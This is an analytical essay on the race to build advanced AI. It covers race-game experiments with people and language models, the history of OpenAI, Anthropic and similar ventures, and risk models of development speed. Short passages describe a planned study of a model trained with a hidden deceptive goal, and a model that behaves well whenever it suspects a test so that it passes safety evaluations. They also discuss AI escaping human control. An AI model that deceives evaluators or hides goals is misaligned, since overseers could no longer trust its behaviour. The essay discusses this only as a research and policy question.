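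Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% group only after seeing how people had behaved in the other two.

They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants in their main analysis. The clearest was that people responded to their opponents' choices. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made one. People who began with an unsafe choice were also somewhat more likely to make unsafe choices later.

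The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. In the fullest regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose UNSAFE if both players had just been safe, but this result was only narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). It was not significant when the analysis left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just been unsafe themselves, the association did not hold and may have been reversed. A new experiment should test the finding before anyone relies on it.

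Everyone in the experiment had a rival. There was no comparison group of people developing alone or competing for a smaller prize, so there is no way to tell how much of the recklessness came from competition. Some people may have chosen UNSAFE just because it paid more in every round.

### Language models in the same game

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game, with 60 player-races each. Over the first five rounds, UNSAFE made up 17% of choices by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% by Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was close to the human average, while three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

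People varied far more than the models. Some participants were almost always safe and others almost always unsafe, whereas most models kept to a narrow range. Models with averages close to the human one did not necessarily play like people. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5.4-nano's.

Instructions made a much larger difference. Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as having one of six attitudes to risk, from very cautious to very fond of it. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make development decisions, how they describe the job may therefore matter more than which agent they choose.

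It is less clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The stronger models might do much better, but without a similar test of them, their rates of unsafe play are poor evidence of how much weight they give to safety.

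### From the game to the company

Players in these experiments risk a few pounds, cannot talk to their opponents and will never meet them again. Heads of AI companies know one another, can negotiate or ask for common rules, and have far more to lose, which might make them more careful than the players. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI would fall on people outside the company that built it, so the company has less reason to be careful than a player, who bears the whole loss from a setback.

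Risky choices are also harder for companies to recognize than for the players, who had a button marked UNSAFE. A company may consider a proposal to test for two weeks instead of four, and the people who approve it may sincerely believe that two weeks are enough. Companies also know less about their rivals. Players saw each other's moves and positions after every round, whereas a company may learn what a rival can do only when the rival releases a product. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model of the race. Even after a release, the company has to guess how far ahead the rival's unreleased systems are and what precautions the rival skipped.

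The finding most likely to apply to real companies is that people respond to what their opponents do. It had the strongest support in the experiment, and people behave similarly in other games where they repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. This response can also reduce risk-taking, since players were less likely to choose UNSAFE after their opponent had played safe. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals likewise slow down if one firm can convince them that it will be slower and more careful. Convincing rivals would be harder for a company than for a player in the experiment, because a company's rivals cannot see its precautions on a screen.

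## Who set out to build a benign AI first, and what became of the plan?

Since 2000, at least five organizations have set out to build a superintelligence that would benefit humanity. From OpenAI onward, the founders distrusted whoever was leading at the time, and each new organization became another competitor in the race its founders feared.

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the first organization in this race, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. According to MIRI (2024), its original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. If that were true, nobody would need to make a superintelligence benign, and any delay would be a waste. Yudkowsky soon decided this was false, and around 2003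 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, now known as alignment.

Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and concluded that they would have been fatal if they had worked at all. He had argued carefully for going ahead at full speed, including reasons to tolerate the risk of a fundamental mistake. He now saw that having good reasons to take a risk does not reduce it.

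Yudkowsky also suggested why researchers find the argument for racing so persuasive. They can easily picture a headline announcing that someone else got there first, and the founders among them know they can run out of money, but they can't picture their own mistake killing six billion people. So they are more afraid of losing to careless rivals if they stop to work on safety than of the danger that work is meant to prevent. Yudkowsky admitted he was guessing about other people's minds, but he used to make the same argument himself.

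Yudkowsky still meant to build the machine. In a video from about 2011, he reasoned that someone has to build a Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us." The quotation comes from a history of the institute compiled by an AI search tool. The computer engineer Wei Dai, who had argued against the plan since 2004, posted that history in the discussion of his *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025). According to the same history, the institute had softened its mission statement by 2013 and would build such a machine only "as necessary".

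The AI researcher Shane Legg was among those who disputed the plan in the comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected the work to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that solved friendliness first was unlikely to win the race and therefore unlikely to affect the future. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness is not a module to add to a finished design, and that researchers who keep an eye on their rivals will not see what the problem requires. Carl Shulman, who later helped to write *Racing to the Precipice*, took a middle position, writing that cutting some precautions to beat a more reckless rival can make sense, but that the argument goes wrong when people apply it in a biased way. This is a serious limitation because nearly every builder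 thinks its rivals are the reckless ones.

### DeepMind, and someone other than Google

Two years after that exchange, Legg co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The institute had played some part in this. Wei Dai cites an article saying that Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Google bought the company in 2014, as Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016* recounts. DeepMind was now rich and clearly ahead, which gave people who worried about AI a specific company to worry about.

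On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. The messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

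Altman did not explain in his first email why Google would be a worse winner. In his next one, in June, he partly did. The new organization would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because a future in which many people held the power seemed safest. But he also proposed that five people would decide whenever it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world. He suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz.

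OpenAI opened in December 2015 with a promise to spread AI as widely as possible. Scott Alexander attacked the idea within a week, in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He thought the founders worried too much about a villain misusing a superintelligence, because people had no right to expect that anybody would have usable control over the first one. He worried more about a race between a "Dr. Good", who understands that a badly designed AI could escape control, and a "Dr. Amoral", who doesn't care, and he argued that publishing everything would help Dr. Amoral.

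A correspondent sent the essay to Musk, who forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". So three weeks after the launch, at least two of the founders privately expected to give up openness, which the public took to be OpenAI's main safeguard.

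OpenAI and DeepMind were already competing hard. On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 to keep them. By February 2016, Musk was writing that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He wanted OpenAI to have "a high sense of urgency".

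### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI says its leaders realized in early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing. That July, Sutskever sent Musk a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best results in the field each year, increase its stock of specialized chips from 600 to 5,000, hire more people and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". None of the four items was about safety. Nobody on the thread seems to have found this strange, presumably because they assumed that a machine built by OpenAI would be the safe one.

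Raising that much money meant setting up a company, and someone would have to run it. Musk wanted initial control and, according to OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, 50–60% of the shares. He said his control would be temporary. On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They were also wary of Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

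Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough, and refused to go on funding OpenAI until the others committed themselves to staying.

In the email, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so seemed "hubristic", and that the prospect of valuable shares had kept them from objecting sooner. They had spent nearly two years trying to beat Google to the most powerful technology in the world before asking who in their own organization would control it. Their objection to Musk was the same as the original objection to Google, and it applies to whoever builds the technology first.

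By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he favored using Tesla, his car company, to pay for a counterweight to Google. Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand and work harder on safety. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Musk left OpenAI's board the next month.

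### A promise to stop competing

OpenAI made Brockman's point a formal commitment that April. Its Charter expressed concern that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

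In theory, this promise is powerful. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model where everyone's capability is public, a leader that is only 0.1 ahead when enmity is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.1. That means a 90% chance of disaster, but any more caution would let its rival overtake. If the rival's enmity falls to 0.1, the same leader can take complete precautions. A runner-up that would rather help than overtake could therefore remove nearly all the danger, if the leader believed the promise.

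But the leader has little reason to believe it. The Charter lets OpenAI judge whether a rival deserves help, and a group formed out of distrust of the leader is unlikely to judge the leader kindly. Nobody can measure the chance of success within two years, and the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Rivals made no matching promise. In September 2026, AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* described OpenAI and Anthropic as "locked in steep competition".

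### Leaving to start another one

By 2021, people were leaving OpenAI itself because they didn't trust its direction. All seven founders of Anthropic had worked there, many in senior positions. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning, and they believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, not only writing about them.

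Vox gives an example of the research Anthropic's founders had in mind. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, planned to train a version of Claude with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible while appearing to pursue another goal, then test whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, thought it might, because simple deception is inefficient. Nobody can settle this without a model capable of deceiving people, which is a good reason for safety researchers to have access to advanced models, but a weaker reason for them to own a company that competes to build the most advanced ones.

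Musk founded xAI in 2023. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) quotes a blog post in which OpenAI's founders complained that he had told them they would fail, "started a competitor" and then sued them. Musk's theory of how to make AI benign, which he described to the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023, was that a machine devoted to understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, since people are an interesting part of it. That is at best a reason to keep some people alive, as a biologist might keep mice.

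Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to build a safe superintelligence and no other product. In their founding statement that June, he and his partners wrote that they planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They meant to avoid commercial pressure by selling nothing until then. This removes one reason to rush, but not the wish to build superintelligence before someone worse does.

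A founder's fear of a reckless winner is a poor guide to how careful the resulting company will be. Founders worried about dangerous AI started both Anthropic and xAI. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine AI companies on safety. Anthropic came first with a C+, while xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and failed. Their scores were 2.66 and 0.65, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*.

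### What "race to the top" means

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a different strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that by a "Race to the Top" he means proving that careful practices are possible and putting companies that don't adopt them at a disadvantage, not hurrying to finish a safe machine before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. The strategy therefore depends on changing how other companies behave and doesn't require Anthropic to finish first.

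Amodei says the pressure comes mainly through hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman soon promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too, as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic's example may well have mattered, but OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack and had its own reasons to reassure people. Looser practices can spread too. The Future of Life Institute notes that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI,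 Google DeepMind and Meta all moved away from earlier bans on military uses and joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defense work.

Amodei concedes "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise its rivals' standards but also accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession to argue that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better practices, and inducing its rivals to run both. He thinks even the best current practices are badly inadequate, which would make the improvement in practices too small to justify the acceleration. Since Amodei accepts in a footnote that a company can still raise others' standards to some extent from behind, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of the benefit.

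Amodei hasn't completely given up the older argument either. Later in the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He denies that Anthropic is rushing to beat other companies, but he reasons about authoritarian states as Altman did about Google in his 2015 email.

### The November 2026 statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement accusing Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while the company "races to build it first". The statement concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) counted at least 80 prominent signers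 at the time.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, said that Anthropic's leaders warn in public that self-improving AI could cause human extinction within a decade, while boasting to investors that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* partly supports him, reporting that the company's stock market filing describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The statement's organizers also object that Anthropic gave up a promise to pause unilaterally, and say that it tried to weaken state laws.

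Some signers want AI to advance more slowly and others want it to advance faster. One signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI. The list shows that Anthropic has lost the trust of very different people, but not that they agree about the race. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is more direct evidence, since he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. AP quotes his view that both companies are "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

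Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Amodei made its case in an essay the same month. He thinks the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, and that Anthropic has made the risk smaller than it would be if the company didn't exist. He says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead to do the right thing, that he now wants legal limits on the pace of AI development, and that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If all this is true, Anthropic can warn of the danger and work on AI without contradicting itself, though critics would object that it is helping to create the danger.

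The commentator Liron Shapira, quoted in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), argues that if the people most worried about AI are building it, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving toward superintelligence.

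### Did the founders speed up the race?

Whether a careful newcomer helps depends largely on how it affects its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of disaster is 40% if an existing company wins and 20% if the newcomer does, and that the newcomer has a one-in-four chance of winning. If the rivals carry on as before, the overall risk falls from 40% to 35%. If the competition makes them hurry and their risk rises to 50%, the overall risk becomes 42.5%, which is worse than without the newcomer. If they copy its precautions and their risk drops to 30%, the overall risk falls to 27.5%. With these numbers, the newcomer reduces the overall risk as long as its rivals' risk stays below about 47%. Amodei and his critics mostly disagree about which of these cases matches reality.

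There is good evidence that a race of some kind would have happened anyway, because Google was a real rival to OpenAI. In 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two main AI groups, had around 100,000 specialized chips, while OpenAI had 600. A few months later Google submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, compared with 20 to 30 from each of the strongest universities.

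But they probably made the race start sooner and kept the competitors closer together. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 and had let the public use it only in limited tests. Less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google began opening its own chatbot, Bard, to the public. Anthropic has said that it had trained an early version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chose not to release it. But one company's release was enough to start the commercial race, and it came from OpenAI, whose founders had wanted to protect the world from Google.

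The case is less clear for the Singularity Institute. One reply in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* distinguishes trying to build a Friendly AI from talking about superintelligence. Hassabis surely didn't start DeepMind for fear that Yudkowsky's small institute would beat him, and DeepMind took a very different technical approach. The institute's talks and introductions probably did bring AI forward, but they also helped to create the field of alignment. People saw early on that warning about AI could also speed it up. In an old forum debate, *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, one participant complained that you can't warn of the dangers of AI "without bragging of their power". Before the post went up, its author had asked others privately whether publishing it might help to start an arms race.

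*What Just Happened*, a critical history of the alignment movement, calls the founders' mistake "jumping down the slippery slope". The phrase describes people who think an outcome is so inevitable that their own contribution hardly matters, and who then become one of its main causes. Altman's first email fits this description. If founders enter the race because they all expect somebody else to build the machine anyway, each of them is right partly because the others reason the same way.

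Some readers of that history doubted that anyone had made a mistake. One thought that making AI more capable was much easier than making it safe, and that drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race toward it. Others thought Anthropic had done more good alignment research than another company would have done in its place, and expected it to support a pause. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes the most general defense, an old argument of Scott Alexander's that critics of AI companies mostly discourage the careful ones, so the reckless ones build AGI first.

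That would justify one careful company. It is harder to see how it justifies later ones, because each new founder also had to believe that the previous careful company wasn't careful enough. Either they were right, and starting with good intentions doesn't offer much protection, or they were wrong and added another competitor to the race without good reason.

### Why the first advocates changed their minds

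Yudkowsky has abandoned the plan. At the end of 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that its latest research push had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made it a priority to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. It thought this very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of. MIRI still thinks a future without superintelligence would be a tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather people first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

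They set out their reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One page of its online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, asks whether the good guys should make sure they have the lead, and answers "No." According to the page, present methods do not produce AI systems that do what their operators intend. Engineers would normally solve such a problem by trial and error, but the first serious error with a superintelligence could be the last. AI engineers have neither a well-understood system nor a safety manual, whereas the operators at Chernobyl had both, though they ignored the manual. Whether the winner means well therefore makes no difference, because an AI does not automatically take on the preferences of the people who build it.

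The conclusion depends on the claim that nobody can align a superintelligence. If a careful builder had a 2% chance of doing so and a careless one had a 1% chance, it would hardly matter who won, and almost any delay would help more than a change of winner. If the chances were 80% and 40%, it would matter a great deal. Amodei's view is closer to the second pair of numbers, which explains much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares.

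Wei Dai thinks the old plan was bad even if a small team could have solved alignment, because a team working quickly and in secret couldn't know that its solution was right. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, opened them to attack by the whole research community, and still learned years later that one of the assumptions was wrong. A closed group in a hurry would be far less likely to notice such an error, and it would be working on a harder problem with much more at stake. Dai also doubts that such a team could have found a legitimate way to decide what the machine should do. He thinks the world was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas fell well short of working, since ideas that almost worked might have been fatal.

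One of his opponents thought this argument went too far. The opponent agreed that nobody should build AGI, but thought that if someone was going to build it anyway, it might be right for a group whose design had survived every check to build theirs first. A careful group could work on the problem, build nothing until it had a solution, and do little harm if it never found one.

Two ideas in this debate are separate, though the founders had usually treated them as one. The first is that a benign superintelligence may have to come before a dangerous one, at least if people can't prevent both forever. The second is that a particular group should make building one its first plan, or try to build it before others do. The second doesn't follow from the first, because many groups could share the work while governments held back the dangerous versions, and then nobody would need to race. Altman moved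 from the first idea to the second in two sentences, and Brockman's later emails suggest that he saw the danger in this but didn't find a way out of it. A cooperative effort could still be fast, since its members would want a solution as soon as possible, but they wouldn't have to build the machine before they had one.

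## Does building faster make a benign design harder?

Armstrong and colleagues' race model subtracts a team's precautions directly from its speed but includes no reason why precautions should take time. There are several possible reasons in real AI research, and they suggest that a team in a hurry will understand its machine less well. But a fast team also gets a powerful system to study sooner, and some people expect most of the useful safety work to happen once such a system exists.

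### What haste takes away

Some research steps have to follow one another. Suppose a team suspects that a model works honestly for two weeks and then starts hiding its mistakes. The team has to run the model for two weeks to see the fault, change the training, and run it for two more weeks to learn whether the change helped. A hundred extra researchers could try a hundred changes at once, but each trial would still take two weeks.

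Extra staff can speed up one kind of work more than another. In an invented example, one team would need 24 months for a safety project and the same for a capability project. Six months of the safety work have to be done in sequence, compared with two months of the capability work. If ten teams share the rest, the safety project takes 7.8 months and the capability project 4.2. Both are much faster, but the new model is now ready 3.6 months before anyone knows how to make it safe. Nobody has measured the real proportions, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives a reason to expect a gap of this kind. The harder alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

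Safety work also needs computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes how a company divides the same chips among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan cites a filing in which Anthropic states that demand for computing has historically exceeded supply, so chips used for safety tests could have been earning money or training the next model.

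Faults also cost more to fix when people find them late. In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers wrongly because a lookup table was missing a few entries. Correcting the table in new chips cost almost nothing, but Intel took a charge of $475 million, mostly to replace the old ones. An AI developer can delete bad data cheaply before training. After training, it may have to retrain the model. If the model has already written code or training data for its successor, the developer also has to check that material, perhaps with AI systems that share the fault.

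Finally, a fast builder trains its next model before it understands the last one. A thorough study that takes six months can influence the next model's design if a new model arrives every year. If one arrives every three months, two more have appeared by the time the study is finished. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to think developers are close to this point. In a post quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

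### Gan's model

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan tries to put numbers on the cost of haste. His model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of control, and its hazard, or rate per month, is

λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × d*F*/d*t*] × e^(−*S*)

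*F* is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The first term, *h*, is the danger of using a system with the current capability, and it adds up every month. The second is the danger from change, since a stronger model may have unknown properties. This danger is larger when capability rises faster, but it lasts for less time, so its total depends only on how far capability rises. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers.

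In this model, building faster is therefore more dangerous only because the builder reaches each level of capability with less safety knowledge. Safety research adds about 0.086 to *S* each month, or 1.03 in a year. Since e^(−1.03) is about 0.36, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36% of what it would have been.

The total hazard over the whole period is *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Capability grows slowly at first and then very fast, because better AI speeds up the research. At full speed, the first half of the rise takes 15 months and the second half only three, and three quarters of the total hazard falls in those last three months. The table compares what happens when three companies race with what happens when a rule sets the same research share for all three.

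| Who sets the pace | Computing used for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

All three rows keep safety research at 5% of computing. If the common rule also raises that share to 25%, the probability falls to 4.1%. The rule sets the pace that is best for the companies jointly, so harm to anyone else does not affect the pace.

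The companies race because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and because a company that arrives late could lose the market. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers *H* by at least 0.0025, while a racing company needs a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. If one company alone slowed to the common pace, the probability would fall only to 57%. A voluntary safety accord with no limit on speed, like the one that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the race.

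Better safety research also leads the companies to build faster. If the research became twice as productive and the companies kept to their old pace, the probability would fall from 75% to 32%. But because they would speed up, it would fall only to 44%.

### What the model assumes

Most of these figures rest on guesses. The 18 months and the 75% come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, which offered the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan makes assumptions about how computing is divided, how fast it grows, and how the hazard is spread over the period. He also sets the value of being first at whatever level makes racing companies choose to finish in 18 months, so the 18 months is an input, not a prediction.

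The most important guess is how far safety research reduces the risk. The AI Futures Project supposed that strict regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%, and Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause. That lowers *H* from 1.39 to 0.51, or 37% of its original value. The finding that a year of research cuts the hazard to 36% is therefore mostly the same guess in another form.

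The 69 months also depend on safety knowledge continuing to halve the hazard every eight months for almost six years, making it about 380 times smaller, although most fields run out of easy discoveries well before that. Computing would have to keep doubling every six months, to nearly 3,000 times its starting level. The direction of the result is more robust than its size. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule still reduces it, to 3.8%, but by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

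Slower building reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to learn. If they learn nothing, it increases the danger, because *S* stays at zero and a slower builder faces the same danger from change but spends more months exposed to the systems it already has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system in use adds 0.01 to *H* every month, and that the whole rise in capability adds 1, spread evenly. Without learning, the chance of a catastrophe is 69% if the rise takes 18 months and 74% if it takes 36. If people learn at the rate Gan assumes, the chances are 45% and 34%.

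In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) again allows at most 12 months of delay, but the company devotes all its computing to safety before it starts on capability. Because computing quadruples in a year, a company that starts capability research a year late can repeat its original schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and it puts the rest into safety too. The probability of catastrophe is then about 8%, compared with 47% for the common rule with the same limit on delay, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than Gan's main estimate. However, customers lose all services for the first two years, or 13% of the services' value over five years.

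A company could also do more safety work without slowing down. In Gan's paper on the allocation of computing, moving some computing from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff period. If this is roughly right, haste explains only part of the danger, and the small share of computing that goes to safety explains much of the rest. But all these results depend on how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which, as Gan acknowledges, nobody has measured.

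### When is extra time useful?

Amodei (2026), who now wants to slow AI development, thinks a pause in 2023 would have "made little sense". In his view, its supporters could not say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or hacking, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

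No 2023 model could have organized an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and researchers learned things from that attack that they could not have learned from a weaker system. But Amodei also wants more time for the public to deliberate about how to use AI, and that could have started in 2023. His argument can also be repeated every year, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. A builder can therefore always find a reason to slow down later, and nobody knows which year will be the last safe one.

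The AI Futures Project also argues that extra time is worth more late in the takeoff period, when haste is most dangerous and smarter AI systems could help with alignment. It criticizes fixed limits on the computing power used for capability research, including one it proposes itself, because most of the time gained comes early.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects a "safety windfall" once the system that needs to be made safe exists. Researchers could then test that system instead of weaker ones, and use its abilities in their work. He supposes that safety progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that builders should move quickly toward powerful AI and pause briefly before deploying it fully.

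Builders who follow this advice would have to slow down just when racing gives them the greatest advantage. Bostrom notes that any lead a developer has today is a matter of months, and a rival could use up the windfall period by catching up. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the second half of the rise in capability takes only three months, which leaves little time to notice that a pause is due, let alone agree on one. Experiments are also most dangerous on the system that is most worth studying.

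Bostrom adds safety tests to one version of his model, so that builders can deploy a system early if it passes and wait if it fails. In this version, a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails half of its tests. But today's models often suspect that they are being tested. A dangerous system that behaved well whenever it suspected a test might pass every time, and builders would then deploy it early when they should wait.

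### What delay costs

Amodei writes that his father died just a few years before a cure for his disease arrived. Bostrom extends this concern to everyone, since about 170,000 people die every day and a benign superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He compares building one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If launching now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the average is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below 97%.

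But people could also wait for the machine to become safer. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a continuous rate *r*, the delay that gives people the most years of life is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best. The table gives the best delay in years for several cases.

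| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 75% | 7.9 | 13.2 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

Long delays are best when the risk is high and safety work makes steady but not rapid progress. Waiting achieves little if there is almost no progress, and a short delay is enough if progress is very fast. Gan guesses that the risk starts at 75% and falls each year to 36% of its value the year before. With those numbers, the formula gives a best delay of about 3.4 years, by which time the risk is about 2%. The comparison is rough, because Bostrom puts all the risk at a single launch. Still, a fairly long delay can be best even under a method that counts only the lives of people now alive and that Bostrom uses to argue against long delays.

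The formula also seems to overstate how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, roughly 0.8% of humanity dies each year, but the formula uses 2.5% because it gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, when most people die old. With 0.8%, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year rises from about eight months to roughly a decade.

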